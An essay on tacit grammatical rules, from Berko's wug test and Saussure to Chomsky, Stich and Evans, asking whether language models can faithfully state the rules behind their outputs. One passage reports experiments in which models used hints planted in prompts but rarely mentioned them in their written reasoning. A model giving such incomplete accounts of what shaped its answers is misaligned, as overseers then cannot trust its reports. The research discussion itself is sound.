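# Tacit grammar and whether language models can report the rules they follow

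## Applying, judging and stating a rule

A tacit rule is one that shapes what a person does even though the person cannot state it. The standard examples come from grammar. Native speakers follow many rules of sound and word order and notice at once when someone breaks one, but they can rarely say what the rule is. Ferdinand de Saussure and Claude Lévi-Strauss made such unconscious structure central to their theories of language and culture, and Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of grammar "competence". Researchers have recently asked whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can report the rules they follow.

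### The English plural

English spells the regular plural with -s or -es, but speakers pronounce it in three ways. *Cats* ends in an s sound, *dogs* in a z sound, and *horses* in an extra syllable, iz. The last sound of the noun settles which one a speaker uses:

- After s, z, sh, zh, ch and j, the ending is iz, as in *glasses* and *watches*.
- After the other voiceless consonants, which speakers make without vibrating the vocal cords (p, t, k, f and the th of *moth*), the ending is s, as in *cups* and *cats*.
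- After every other sound, including all the vowels, the ending is z, as in *beds*, *dogs* and *bees*.

Many people who have obeyed this rule all their lives have never noticed that *dogs* ends in a z.

A child who says *witches* might have memorised the word. Berko's *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) avoided this problem by using invented nouns. Berko showed children a picture of a birdlike animal and told them it was a wug. Then she showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ..." Eighty children between four and seven years old took the whole test, 19 from a preschool and 61 from a first grade, and some other preschoolers took half of it. Twelve adults, all college graduates, supplied the answers that counted as correct.

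| Noun | Correct ending | Children who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| glass (a real word) | iz | 91% |
| wug | z | 91% |
| lun | z | 86% |
| tor | z | 85% |
| heaf | s (or *heaves*) | 82% |
| kra | z | 79% |
| tass | iz | 36% |
| gutch | iz | 36% |
| kazh | iz | 31% |
| niz | iz | 28% |

Nobody had ever said *wugs* to these children, so they must have had something more general than a list of remembered plurals. Their rule still differed from the adult one. Nearly all of them could say *glasses*, but only about a third said *tasses* for the plural of *tass*, which differs from *glass* only in its opening sounds. Most of the others said "one tass, two tass" with conviction. Berko concluded that the children added s or z to a new noun unless it already ended in a hissing or buzzing sound, when they left it unchanged.

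Berko also noticed that *wug* is an easy case. English does not allow an s sound right after a g at the end of a word, so a child who adds any hissing sound to *wug* has to pronounce it as z. Children have a real choice only after vowels and after l, n and r, where English permits both sounds, as in *hens* and *hence*. With nouns like *lun* and *kra*, which allow this choice, no child chose s. Berko therefore suggested that the plural rule might be just "add z", and that a general habit of pronunciation turns the z into s after sounds like k. This rule and the longer one produce the same plurals, so we cannot tell from the children's answers which one they followed.

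Berko did not ask the children for the rule, though she wrote that it would be interesting to ask them "how do you make the plural?" if there were some way to do it. She did ask them why certain compound words have the names they have. One answer was that an airplane is a plain thing that goes in the air, and another was that Friday is the day for fried fish. One child and one of the college graduates both said that you hold a handkerchief in your hand and go "kerchoo". These answers show how readily people who use a word correctly will supply a wrong reason for it, though not what the children would have said about plurals, because the origin of a word is a matter of history and not a rule that speakers apply.

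### Adjective order

English speakers say *a big blue box* and find *a blue big box* odd. The writer Mark Forsyth gives the order of adjectives as opinion, size, age, shape, colour, origin, material and purpose in New Hampshire Public Radio's *BBC Editor Highlights Often Overlooked English Language Rule* (2016). Even people who work with language professionally may be unable to explain the pattern. In *Letter to the poet, W.H. Auden, 7 Jun 1955*, Tolkien (1955) recalled that when he wrote a story at about seven, his mother told him one could not say "a green great dragon". He wrote "I wondered why, and still do" when he was a professor of English at Oxford.

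In *Subjectivity Predicts Adjective Ordering Preferences*, Scontras, Degen and Goodman asked native speakers to compare pairs of phrases, such as "the red small chair" and "the small red chair", by moving a slider towards the one that sounded more natural. The ratings of 45 speakers closely matched the order of adjectives in large collections of speech and writing.

The rule behind the ratings is harder to identify, and linguists have offered competing accounts since 1898. Scontras and colleagues propose that the less subjective adjective goes closer to the noun, so *big* comes before *blue* because people disagree more about what is big than about what is blue. Subjectivity ratings accounted for 85% of the variation in ordering preferences for 26 adjectives, but only 61% for a larger set of 78, even with superlatives such as *biggest* left out. The preference almost disappears when two adjectives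 are about equally subjective, as *yellow* and *square* are, and a fixed list like Forsyth's gives no reason to expect that.

### Three abilities

These examples involve three abilities. Applying a rule means producing forms that follow it, as when a child says *wugs*. Judging means telling good cases from bad ones, as when a speaker prefers *the small red chair*. Stating means putting the rule into words.

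People are much worse at stating grammar rules than at applying them. In 1992 the researchers Green and Hecht gave 300 people twelve English sentences, each with one mistake underlined, and asked them to correct the mistake and write down the rule. *An Exploration of Explicit and Implicit Learning of Rules* (Ayliff, 2006) reports that 50 of these people, native speakers at an English comprehensive school, corrected 96% of the mistakes and gave a correct rule for 42%. Ayliff repeated the test with 264 South African students, and the 27 native speakers among them corrected 94% and gave a correct rule for only 23%. None of the 27 could state the rule for negation with *do* or for the present perfect. Both studies accepted rules of thumb and slips in terminology, so strict marking does not explain the gap. The test does not clearly separate applying a rule from judging a sentence, because the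 underlining had already shown people where the mistake was.

Green and Hecht's German university students, who had learned English in classrooms, corrected 97% of the mistakes, about the same as the English pupils, but stated 85% of the rules. People can evidently learn to state a rule separately from learning to follow it, and most do so at school.

Whether people can state a rule also depends on how they are asked. Ayliff (2006), in *Knowledge Sources in L2 Learning*, tested 60 students, 27 of them native speakers, who had all passed school English at first-language level. Given twenty sentences and no help, they stated 24% of the rules. Given a list of fifty rules to choose from, they picked the right one 51% of the time, while their correction rate stayed at about 93%. Some of the students who seemed not to know a rule may therefore have lacked the grammatical vocabulary to state it,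 or failed to recall a lesson from school. But picking a rule from a list is much easier than stating one, because a person can match the mistake against the descriptions, and the students still missed about half.

### Language models

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that training tunes until the network predicts text well. Given the start of a text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Programmers do not write rules of grammar into the network, so whatever grammar it follows comes from training.

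A prompt is the text that a user gives the model to continue or answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Companies use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, and researchers use it to give a model a behaviour they want to study.

There are two ways to find out what a model has learned about grammar. A researcher can measure the probability that the model assigns to a whole sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

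P(sentence) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × ...

This string probability is not a direct score for grammar, because length and rare words also lower it. Researchers therefore compare minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one feature, only one of which is acceptable. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested this reasoning on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences are not matched in pairs.

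The other way is to ask the model a question about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. Such a question is called a metalinguistic prompt. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, used both methods on the same material. One item begins with the question "Who did Phil give a book to?" The natural reply stresses *senator*, as in "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", and a reply that stresses *book* sounds wrong. Pasternak first checked which reply had the higher probability as a continuation. He also showed the model both replies, labelled A and B, and asked it to choose the better one. In another version, he showed one reply at a time and asked whether it was acceptable.

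The methods can give different results for the same model. The smaller models that Pasternak tested did better on probabilities than on questions, while some of the larger ones did much better on questions. He loosely compares the two methods to producing and understanding language. In the terms used for speakers, string probability comes closest to applying a rule and a metalinguistic prompt elicits a judgment, but neither requires the model to state the rule.

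### Self-reports

A self-report is a model's statement about its own behaviour or the rule behind it. A model that states the rule for English plurals may only be repeating what it read in a textbook, so a better test uses a rule that isn't in any book.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) fine-tuned models to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which of two washing machines Gregor Samsa would choose. Each character had secret weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The correct choice was the machine with the higher total after multiplying each attribute by its weight. The training examples included the choices but not the weights. The researchers then asked the model, in a new conversation, what weights it would use.

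A decision rule is the regularity that maps a model's inputs to its choices. If the model chooses as though noise has twice the weight of price, that ratio is part of its decision rule. Researchers can estimate the weights statistically from a long series of choices, without relying on the model's own description of them.

A self-report is faithful if it matches what the model does. For example, the report "Noise counts twice as much as price" is faithful if the model's choices give noise twice the weight of price. Atkinson and colleagues measure faithfulness as the correlation between the weights the model reports and the weights recovered from its choices.

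A self-report is grounded if the same internal state causes both the report and the behaviour. Suppose a model's report that Samsa dislikes noise is based only on the fact that most shoppers dislike it. The report may match the model's choices, but only by luck. If the report is grounded, changing the state that makes the model avoid noisy machines should also change the report.

Privileged access means knowing something about oneself that an equally informed outsider could not know as well. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person knows directly but others must infer from outward signs. A correct report does not prove privileged access. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them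 the thermometer when they wake. The person can then correctly report a fever, and the fever did cause the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. To show privileged access in the washing-machine case, the model would have to report its weights better than an outside observer who had studied the same choices.

Stating a general rule also differs from explaining one answer. Answering "How do you weigh noise against price?" requires a rule that covers every choice, while answering "Why did you pick this machine?" requires an explanation of only one. Berko's unasked question about plurals concerned a general rule, and her questions about *airplane* and *Friday* each concerned one word. Much of the evidence about models concerns single answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints in a prompt; the models used the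 hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning. A model could fail to report what influenced one answer and still describe its general tendencies correctly, or it could recite the general rule and misreport why it gave a particular answer. The comparison with grammar mainly concerns the general rule, because speakers follow general rules that they cannot state.

If speakers cannot state the rules of their language, should we expect a language model to be unable to state the rules behind its outputs? And if a model does state a rule, how could we tell whether it is the rule the model follows?

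## Unconscious structure in Saussure, Boas and Lévi-Strauss

The idea that speakers follow rules they do not know became a principle of research early in the twentieth century. The Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure used it to help explain why nobody can change a language at will, and the anthropologist Franz Boas used it to explain why language is easier to study than custom. Claude Lévi-Strauss, a French anthropologist, later extended it to marriage, kinship and table manners. Their claims differed, and they lead to different expectations about how a speaker or a language model will answer a question about its own rules.

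### Saussure's langue

Saussure taught three courses on general linguistics at the University of Geneva between 1906 and 1911, and destroyed his lecture outlines after using them. After his death, two colleagues who had missed the last lectures, Charles Bally and Albert Sechehaye, reconstructed his theory from students' notebooks. Their reconstruction appeared in English as *Course in General Linguistics* (1959). They admitted in the preface that Saussure would probably not have authorised it, so it is unwise to rely heavily on the exact wording of any one sentence.

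The *Course* separates langue from parole. Parole is the individual act of speaking, in which a person combines words to express a thought and says them aloud. Langue is the shared system of signs and grammar that makes this possible. When one person says "dog" to another, the idea of a dog calls up a sound pattern in the speaker's mind, the speaker pronounces it, and the listener gets from the sound back to the idea. This works only because both have learned the same pairing of sound and idea. Saussure added that people who lose the power of speech still have langue if they understand what they hear.

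Langue is a social product that speakers absorb passively and that no individual can create or change alone. Each speaker's version differs slightly, so Saussure described the shared system as a sort of average and wrote that language "is not complete in any speaker". Studdert-Kennedy, writing on the evolution of language, compares langue and its speakers to a species and its varied members.

Saussure's remark about unconscious rules comes in a discussion of why languages resist deliberate change. Speakers, he said, "are largely unconscious of the laws of language", and people can hardly reform laws they are unaware of. He considered this a minor reason. One of the more basic reasons was that signs are arbitrary, so people have no grounds for arguing that the English *sister* is better or worse than the French *soeur*. Another was that a language is too complex to grasp without reflection,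 and its daily users do not reflect on it.

"Largely" leaves room for some awareness. According to the *Course*, French speakers notice that *enseignement* (teaching) is related to *enseigner* (to teach) in one way and to *jugement* (judgment) in another. Speakers also feel that the Latin endings in *domini*, *regis* and *rosarum* do the same job, although the endings sound nothing alike. These are judgments, not statements of a rule. Saussure thought that a grammarian's classification must match the associations in speakers' minds, but that we never know exactly how far speakers' awareness goes. So he left open how much of the system a speaker could report.

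### Boas on language and custom

Boas worked on the indigenous languages of North America, whose grammars make distinctions that surprise English speakers. In Haida, a language of the north-west coast, a verb can include a prefix for the shape of the thing it concerns. Boas's *Handbook of American Indian Languages* gives one prefix for feather-shaped objects, used in the Haida for "a feather floated ashore", and another for dumb-bell shapes such as a dogfish's liver. A third covers small, very slender objects, including certain teapots.

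Boas held that speakers never become conscious of such classifications. He thought that customs also have unconscious origins, but that people often become conscious of them and then start to explain them. In *Structural Anthropology*, Lévi-Strauss (1963) quotes him as saying that customs in this way "give rise to secondary reasoning and to reinterpretations". For example, someone might say that people shake hands to show that they are not holding weapons, but hardly anyone shakes hands for that reason today. Boas concluded that linguists have an advantage over other students of culture because they can trace how a grammatical category developed without having to set aside people's explanations of it.

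According to the historian George Stocking, Boas argued against theories of racial difference in mental ability by claiming that tradition shapes the habits of all human beings and that they all rationalise those habits.

Boas drew the line between language and custom too sharply. The child and the college graduate who explained the word "handkerchief" to Berko by saying that you hold it and go "kerchoo" were rationalising about language. Boas, however, was writing about grammatical categories, which few people other than linguists ever discuss. Lévi-Strauss called the difference between language and custom one of degree.

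### Trubetzkoy's programme and kinship

Lévi-Strauss fled France in 1941 and took a post at the New School in New York, where, according to a British Academy memoir, he met the linguist Roman Jakobson and came under the influence of his structural analysis. He took his method from this school of linguistics, and in particular from four steps set out by the linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy:

- Move from conscious linguistic phenomena to their "unconscious infrastructure".
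- Study the relations between terms, and not the terms as independent things.
- Show how the terms form a system.
- Look for general laws.

The sounds of English illustrate the first three steps. English speakers tell *pat* from *bat* by whether the vocal cords vibrate on the first consonant. The same contrast separates t from d, k from g and s from z, so a single opposition organises many pairs of sounds. Linguists call the sounds that distinguish words *phonemes* and the properties that distinguish phonemes, such as this vibration, *distinctive features*. Speakers rely on these features constantly but are rarely aware of them.

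Lévi-Strauss looked for the same kind of pattern in families. He compared the Trobriand Islanders of Melanesia with the Cherkess of the Caucasus, using reports by earlier writers.

| Relationship | Trobriand Islanders | Cherkess |
|---|---|---|
| Husband and wife | tender | distant in public |
| Father and son | free and familiar | hostile |
| Brother and sister | under a strict taboo | tender |
| Mother's brother and nephew | antagonistic | helpful |

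Lévi-Strauss saw the same proportion in both societies. A boy gets on with his mother's brother much as that uncle gets on with his sister, and he gets on with his father much as his parents do with each other. Someone who knows one pair can infer the other. This law can hold without any Trobriander knowing it, just as people can speak English without knowing about vocal cords. The comparison is also open to correction. Lévi-Strauss rewrote part of the essay in 1957 after a colleague, Luc de Heusch, told him that one of his examples was wrong.

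Lévi-Strauss wrote of "unconscious structure" and, when reporting Trubetzkoy, of unconscious infrastructure. People often call what he was looking for "deep structure", which is an understandable confusion because he sometimes described structures as lying at a greater or lesser depth. But "deep structure" is Chomsky's technical term from the 1960s for the underlying form of a single sentence, from which grammatical rules derive the form that people pronounce. Lévi-Strauss's structures are patterns of relations across a whole system of sounds or kin.

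### Four claims about what people can say

Lévi-Strauss made several logically independent claims about what people know of their own rules. The most familiar is that speakers are unaware of the laws of their language. He wrote that when we talk, we are not conscious of its grammar, and ordinarily not of its phonemes either.

Lévi-Strauss wrote that people asked about a custom usually answer that things have always been this way, or that the gods or the ancestors commanded it. If they offer an interpretation, he considered it a secondary elaboration, an explanation given afterwards rather than the reason they follow the custom. He said much the same about table manners, dress and many political attitudes in his own society, which people keep up mainly out of inertia. He also thought that explanations soon become habits themselves, so that people repeat an idea from psychoanalysis as automatically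 as they follow a custom. He said that there is rarely any doubt that the stated reasons are remote from the real ones, but an anthropologist can call a particular explanation a rationalisation only after finding out by other means why people keep the custom.

His third claim was a reply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had argued that social scientists inevitably alter what they study. Lévi-Strauss thought language was an exception, because a linguist who discovers a rule of her own language goes on speaking exactly as before. He wrote that the scholar's knowledge "always remains dissociated from his experience as a speaking agent". He reported no test of this, and "always" is too strong, because pupils who learn at school not to write "me and him went" sometimes change how they write, and even how they talk. The claim is more plausible for rules that nobody needs to be taught, such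 as the plural.

Lévi-Strauss held that people's own theories of their society can be right. He thought many societies that anthropologists called primitive had "home-made" models of their marriage rules that were better than those of professional anthropologists. He thought even a mistaken model deserves study, because the kind of mistake is a fact about the society. His example was the Bororo of Brazil, whose village layout matches what they consciously believe about their social organisation. He argued that this belief is illusory and even contradicts how their society works. An anthropologist who relied on the layout to understand Bororo society would be misled, but would still learn what the Bororo think.

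This last claim does not fit easily with another remark in the same essay. Lévi-Strauss said that conscious models, usually known as norms, are "by definition very poor ones" because they serve to perpetuate a practice and not to explain it. For example, a teacher who forbids pupils to end a sentence with a preposition is stating a norm that badly describes how English speakers talk. Lévi-Strauss even thought that norms make an obvious structure harder to find. The two remarks are compatible if a norm can be accurate by luck, or because some members of the society have thought hard about it. In that case, knowing that a rule is conscious is not enough to tell whether it is correct.

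### What the claims predict

Each claim predicts a different answer when we ask a person or a language model about the rules they follow. Suppose we ask "How do you make the plural?", which Berko never asked the children.

| Claim | Answer to expect | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers are unaware of their rules | Silence, or "it just sounds right" | A correct rule from someone who has never studied grammar |
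| People give secondary elaborations | A confident reason that is not the real one | Explanations that keep matching the behaviour, even for unusual rules |
| A scholar's knowledge is cut off from practice | The correct rule, learned by study | A new belief about the rule changes the plurals that the person produces |
| Home-made models may be accurate | Correct statements of some rules and patterned mistakes about others | Statements that are no better than guesses |

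Boas's distinction suggests that people will offer rationalisations for matters they often discuss and say little about those that nobody discusses. This is of limited help in interpreting chatbots, which seldom stay silent, whether or not they have anything to report.

A correct answer is harder to interpret than a wrong one. A linguist who learned the plural rule from a textbook can report it faithfully, but her report is not grounded, because it came from the book and not from her own speech. If she had worked out the rule by listening to herself, her speech would have helped to cause the report, but she would still lack privileged access, because a colleague could have worked out the same rule from a recording. A language model that correctly states a rule of English may be in either position, and we cannot tell which from the statement alone.

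### Whether the structures are real

All of this assumes that an unconscious rule exists for people to be right or wrong about. A sceptic may reply that the rule exists only in the analyst's description. The American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber complained that everything that is not wholly shapeless has a structure, so the word adds nothing "except to provoke a degree of pleasant puzzlement". A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, a British anthropologist, similarly objected to treating culture as a thing in its own right, arguing that only human beings and their relations exist. Saussure said that in linguistics the viewpoint seems to create the object.

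Lévi-Strauss's method is also a concern. Gillard argues in *Supertext* that he tended to start from what he took to be the deepest structures of the mind and derive his hypotheses about culture from them. According to the British Academy memoir, he did his fieldwork in a team and had relatively little command of the local languages. This matters for the claim that people cannot explain their customs, because an interviewer who speaks a language badly may miss a good explanation.

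A political form of the objection concerns who gets to say what the rules are. *Boas and the Culture of Racism* (Savage Minds, 2014) describes a criticism by the anthropologists Richard Bauman and Charles Briggs, who argue that on Boas's view only anthropologists can escape the categories of their own culture. Experts would then know what is good for other people better than those people do. This is a reason to want evidence for unconscious categories that does not depend on the expert's authority, though it does not show that the categories are unreal.

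Lévi-Strauss conceded that social structure has to do with models that anthropologists build and not with empirical reality itself. But he added that some models are better than others, and that the best is the simplest one that derives from the facts alone and accounts for all of them. When two researchers broke kinship terms down into components such as sex and generation, he used this standard to reject the result because it was more complicated than the data and explained nothing.

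Lévi-Strauss's stronger reply came from the study of sounds. He said that distinctive features have an objective existence that is psychological, physiological and even physical. There are fewer of them than there are phonemes, and a linguist can use them to reconstruct the whole system. This is a good answer for sounds, because anyone can measure whether the vocal cords vibrate, but he had nothing comparable for marriage or kinship. Kroeber had doubts about the word "structure", but he and Jane Richardson had found that the proportions of women's dresses changed over three centuries according to mathematical laws. Nobody had noticed this regularity before, but it may have no counterpart in the mind of anyone who wore the dresses.

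An essay by the anthropologist Barbara Ward on fishermen in South China shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Summarising Lévi-Strauss, she calls the people's own models conscious and the observers' models unconscious. But observers are conscious of the models they build. Calling such a model unconscious assumes that it also describes something in the minds of the people being studied, which is what the sceptic doubts. The same doubt applies to the children in Berko's study, whose plurals fit both a rule with three endings and the rule "add z". The second rule is simpler and may be the better model, but that does not prove that the children followed it.

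### Language models as models of langue

Several recent writers have connected structuralism with language models. The Jester's *the third Yes*, a newsletter essay, reports that the literary scholar Ted Underwood called the models "a triumph for cultural theory" in 2023. Underwood compared a model's internal system of constraints to langue, and each text it produces to parole. Weatherby (2025), in *Language Machines*, argues that AI systems create culture, and rejects the common belief that they simulate cognition. Robin Manley, who interviewed Weatherby for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, writes in summary that the models have separated language from cognition in a way that corresponds to earlier structuralist theories.

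Underwood's analogy has some merit. Saussure described langue as a storehouse that members of a community fill by speaking, and a language model acquires its grammar from the writing of many people. The distinction between langue and parole also partly matches the one between the network's probabilities and the tokens that the program picks from them. But for Saussure, parole is a wilful act in which a person expresses a thought, whereas the program usually picks the token partly at random. The network also learns much that Saussure would have kept out of langue, such as facts about the world and the habits of particular authors.

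If Weatherby is right that language models produce language without cognition, they also produce statements about their own grammar without cognition. Such a statement would reflect which claims about grammar are likely in the texts the model learned from, and it could be correct even if the model had not examined anything. A network could still, in principle, learn to report its own states during training, but a fluent and correct answer is not enough to show that it has.

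A model also learns from different material than a child does. Boas valued grammar because speakers don't add secondary explanations to it. A language model's training texts include grammar books, style guides and arguments about usage, so the model learns the community's theories about its language along with the language itself. Some of these theories are accurate, and others are the kind of norms Lévi-Strauss distrusted.

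When a model states a rule, it could therefore be giving the rule that the community follows, the rule in the community's books, or the rule that its own network applies. For most of English grammar, these are so similar that a correct answer doesn't show which one the model is giving. They differ more when a speaker departs from the community's usage. Most of Berko's children said "one tass, two tass", and a child who did so but recited the adult rule for plurals would have correctly described English but not her own speech. A language model could make the same mistake if it described speakers or models in general when asked about its own behaviour, and there is some evidence that models do this.

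## What it means to have a rule one cannot state

Saussure thought the rules of a language belonged to a community. Noam Chomsky thinks they are in each speaker's mind, and that most of them are beyond the speaker's awareness. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about what it means to have such rules. The main difficulty is that different sets of rules can produce the same sentences, so we need some reason to say that a person, or a neural network, has one set rather than another.

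### Chomsky's claim

In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguishes competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. People abandon sentences halfway, change their plans and make slips, so a recording of ordinary speech is an imperfect guide to what they know. Chomsky therefore studies an ideal speaker who has no such lapses. He relates his distinction to Saussure's *langue* and *parole*, but rejects Saussure's view of *langue* as a mere inventory of items, because an inventory does not explain how people understand sentences they have never heard.

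Chomsky's explanation is that speakers have a generative grammar, a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structure to every sentence of a language. One rule might say that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner, an adjective and a noun, as in *the small chair*. Traditional grammars give examples and list exceptions but rely on an intelligent reader to work out the regular pattern, whereas a generative grammar states that pattern in full. Some of its rules can apply to their own results, as when *the key* becomes *the key to the cabinet* and then *the key to the cabinet in the hall*, so a finite set of rules covers infinitely many sentences.

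Chomsky says it is obvious that every speaker has "mastered and internalized" a grammar of their language, but speakers may be unaware of its rules and even unable to become aware of them. What they say about their own knowledge may also be wrong. Most of the mental processes involved are "far beyond the level of actual or even potential consciousness". A grammar is therefore a theory of "what the speaker actually knows, not what he may report about his knowledge".

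He compares this with vision. A theory of vision explains what people see and how they see it. Their opinions about how sight works do not settle whether the theory is right, but he adds that they can be useful and even compelling evidence.

Chomsky relies much more on speakers' judgments about sentences than on their statements of rules, though speakers may need prompting even to make these judgments. His example is "I had a book stolen", which can mean that someone stole a book from me, that I got someone to steal one, or that I had almost succeeded in stealing one. Few people notice all three meanings unaided, but most accept them once they hear each in a longer sentence. Chomsky holds that hearing these longer sentences teaches them nothing new about English.

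Chomsky's passage about awareness is a remark on method, and he reports no experiment to support it. He says that speakers' reports may be wrong, not that they usually are. He also warns that a grammar is not a model of a speaker or hearer, because it does not describe the steps people take to produce or understand a sentence. This makes it hard to say what evidence would show that a speaker has one grammar rather than another.

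### Whether speakers know their grammar

In *What Every Speaker Knows* (1971), the philosopher Stephen Stich objected to saying that speakers "know" the rules of a generative grammar. People who know something, he argued, have usually thought of it at some time, will say it if asked, and can at least understand a sentence that expresses it. Most speakers do none of this with the rules of a grammar, and some could never understand them. Stich concluded that a grammar describes speakers who do not know it, just as a theory of trajectories describes a projectile. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the similar example of a cyclist rounding a corner. Equations describe how she keeps her balance, but adding that she tacitly knows them explains nothing more.

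Thomas Nagel had suggested a way to tell the difference. Psychoanalysts say that patients have unconscious beliefs, and a patient who at first denies such a belief may later recognise it as their own. Nagel required this recognition to come "from the inside" and not merely from watching one's own behaviour. He thought speakers often have the same experience when they hear an accurate rule of grammar. Stich replied that nobody recognises the rules of modern grammars in this way. Linguists have to work out what the rules imply and laboriously check the results against their judgments.

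Nagel's test is hard to pass even for the English plural. A person who hears the rule for the first time will probably check it by saying a few words aloud, in which case she is observing her own behaviour rather than recognising directly that she follows the rule.

Stich also denied that speakers have stored knowledge of which sentences are grammatical. He imagined a Bedouin who knows nothing of compass points but always turns the right way at a dry riverbed. The man knows that he must turn *this way*, but not that he must turn thirty degrees in a certain compass direction. Similarly, a speaker without the concept of grammaticality may know that a new sentence is like certain others. Stich accepted this, but he thought the speaker learns it only on hearing the sentence, as people learn how a wine tastes by tasting it. He held that a child acquires the capacity to form such beliefs. Stich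 admitted that his conviction on this point "far outruns my arguments".

If he is right, a judgment describes how a phrase strikes the speaker rather than reporting a stored rule. Someone who finds *a blue big box* odd may know no more about the cause than a wine drinker knows about the chemistry of wine.

### Subdoxastic states

Something in a speaker's mind must still produce these judgments. Stich, in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), used the term "subdoxastic" for states that help cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. Unlike these states, beliefs are consciously accessible and combine with one another to produce new beliefs.

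Suppose a linguist's mind uses a certain rule of grammar, and she believes that if English has this rule, her rival's theory is wrong. If she also believed that English has the rule, she would conclude that the theory is wrong. But if the rule is only a subdoxastic state, she may never draw that conclusion. She could even publish an article denying that the rule exists while following it throughout.

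A person can have conscious access to a rule without being able to reason from it. A post on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, imagines someone who can consciously judge that a principle of syntax is true, and so could state it, but does not draw conclusions from it. Being able to state a rule therefore does not prove that the rule is a belief in Stich's sense, and stating a rule and reasoning from it need separate tests.

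### Fitting a rule and being guided by it

In 1970 the philosopher W. V. Quine distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. Behaviour fits a rule whenever the rule correctly describes it, as the laws of astronomy describe a planet's orbit. A rule guides a person only if they know it and can state it, like a pupil who recites "i before e except after c" while spelling *receive*.

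Chomsky's theory requires that a rule can guide speakers who cannot state it. Quine objected that two grammars may allow exactly the same sentences, so that both fit everything a speaker says. For example, the plurals that children produced in Berko's study fit both a rule with three endings and the rule "add z". Quine wanted to know what evidence would decide between such rules, though he did not say that none ever could.

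The philosopher Jerry Fodor had proposed an answer two years earlier. He argued that if someone can do something but cannot explain how, they tacitly know the steps in the best step-by-step simulation of what they do. Stich replied that this would not give us the rules of grammar. A grammar defines which sentences are well formed, not how to recognise them, and many procedures for recognising sentences would agree with the same grammar, including some that never refer to its rules.

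Michael Devitt takes this separation further in *Ignorance of Language* (2006). He regards linguistic competence as a skill, and the rules of a language as rules about sentences, not minds. He compares language to the dance a honeybee uses to show other bees where to find food. Biologists can describe the structure of the dance, but the bee's brain need not contain that description. The bee only needs some mechanism that produces dances of the right form. A speaker likewise needs a mechanism that respects the rules of the language, and Devitt finds no good evidence that it also represents them. If he is right, speakers who try to state a rule have no internal description of it to consult and must work it out from examples, as an outsider would.

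### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans suggested in 1981 how evidence could favour one rule over another that yields the same sentences. He imagined a language with only ten names and ten predicates. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald. A speaker could understand all hundred of the language's sentences in at least three ways.

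| What the speaker has | Separate items | Effect of losing one item | Effect of revising how names and predicates combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of whole sentences | 100 | One sentence goes | One sentence changes at a time |
| Ten names, ten predicates and one rule for combining them | 21 | Losing a name or a predicate removes ten sentences | All 100 sentences change together |
| Ten names and ten predicates, each predicate with its own instructions for combining | 20 | Losing a name or a predicate removes ten sentences | Ten sentences change at a time |

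Evans proposed that tacit knowledge is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own item in the theory. A speaker with the list has a hundred dispositions, while a speaker with a disposition for each word has twenty, each of which explains her understanding of ten sentences.

Both speakers understand the same sentences, but they would learn and forget them differently. If they meet a new name *k* in *Fk* and *Gk*, the speaker with a state for each word can understand the other eight sentences about *k* at once, while the speaker with the list must learn each one. If an injury destroys the state for *a*, the first speaker can no longer understand any of the ten sentences about John, whereas damage to one item on the list removes only one sentence. Evans answers Quine by looking beyond the sentences a speaker now accepts.

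Patterns of learning and loss do not easily distinguish the speaker with 21 items from the one with 20. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed looking at revision as well. Suppose both speakers come to believe that putting a predicate before a name denies it, so that *Fa* now means that John is not bald. The speaker with 21 items has a general rule for combining words and needs to change only that rule, while the speaker with 20 must change the item for every predicate.

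Davies also showed that patterns of loss can mislead. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020), a blog post, describes his example of a speaker who has memorised all hundred sentences and stores them in a ten-by-ten grid. The memory cells depend on two kinds of nutrient. When the supply fails, whole groups of sentences disappear, as if the speaker had lost a word, but the failure has nothing to do with what the sentences mean. The post expresses doubt that revision solves the problem, since a similar accident might produce the same pattern of revision.

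### Knowledge or disposition

Evans distinguished tacit knowledge from belief. The philosopher Crispin Wright explained the difference with a rat that avoids a food because it once made the rat sick. A person who believes the food is poisonous may also avoid it, but she may warn her family too, or eat a little every day to build up immunity. The rat's state leads only to avoidance. Evans held that tacit knowledge of grammar likewise shows itself only in speaking and understanding, and is "inferentially insulated from the rest of the subject's thoughts and beliefs".

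Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project*, sets out two views of what a theory of meaning describes: what speakers implicitly believe about their words, or only their dispositions to form beliefs about whole sentences. Evans holds the second view, on which speakers do not need the concepts that appear in the theory. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* concludes that a state so remote from reasons and concepts "isn't any form of knowledge".

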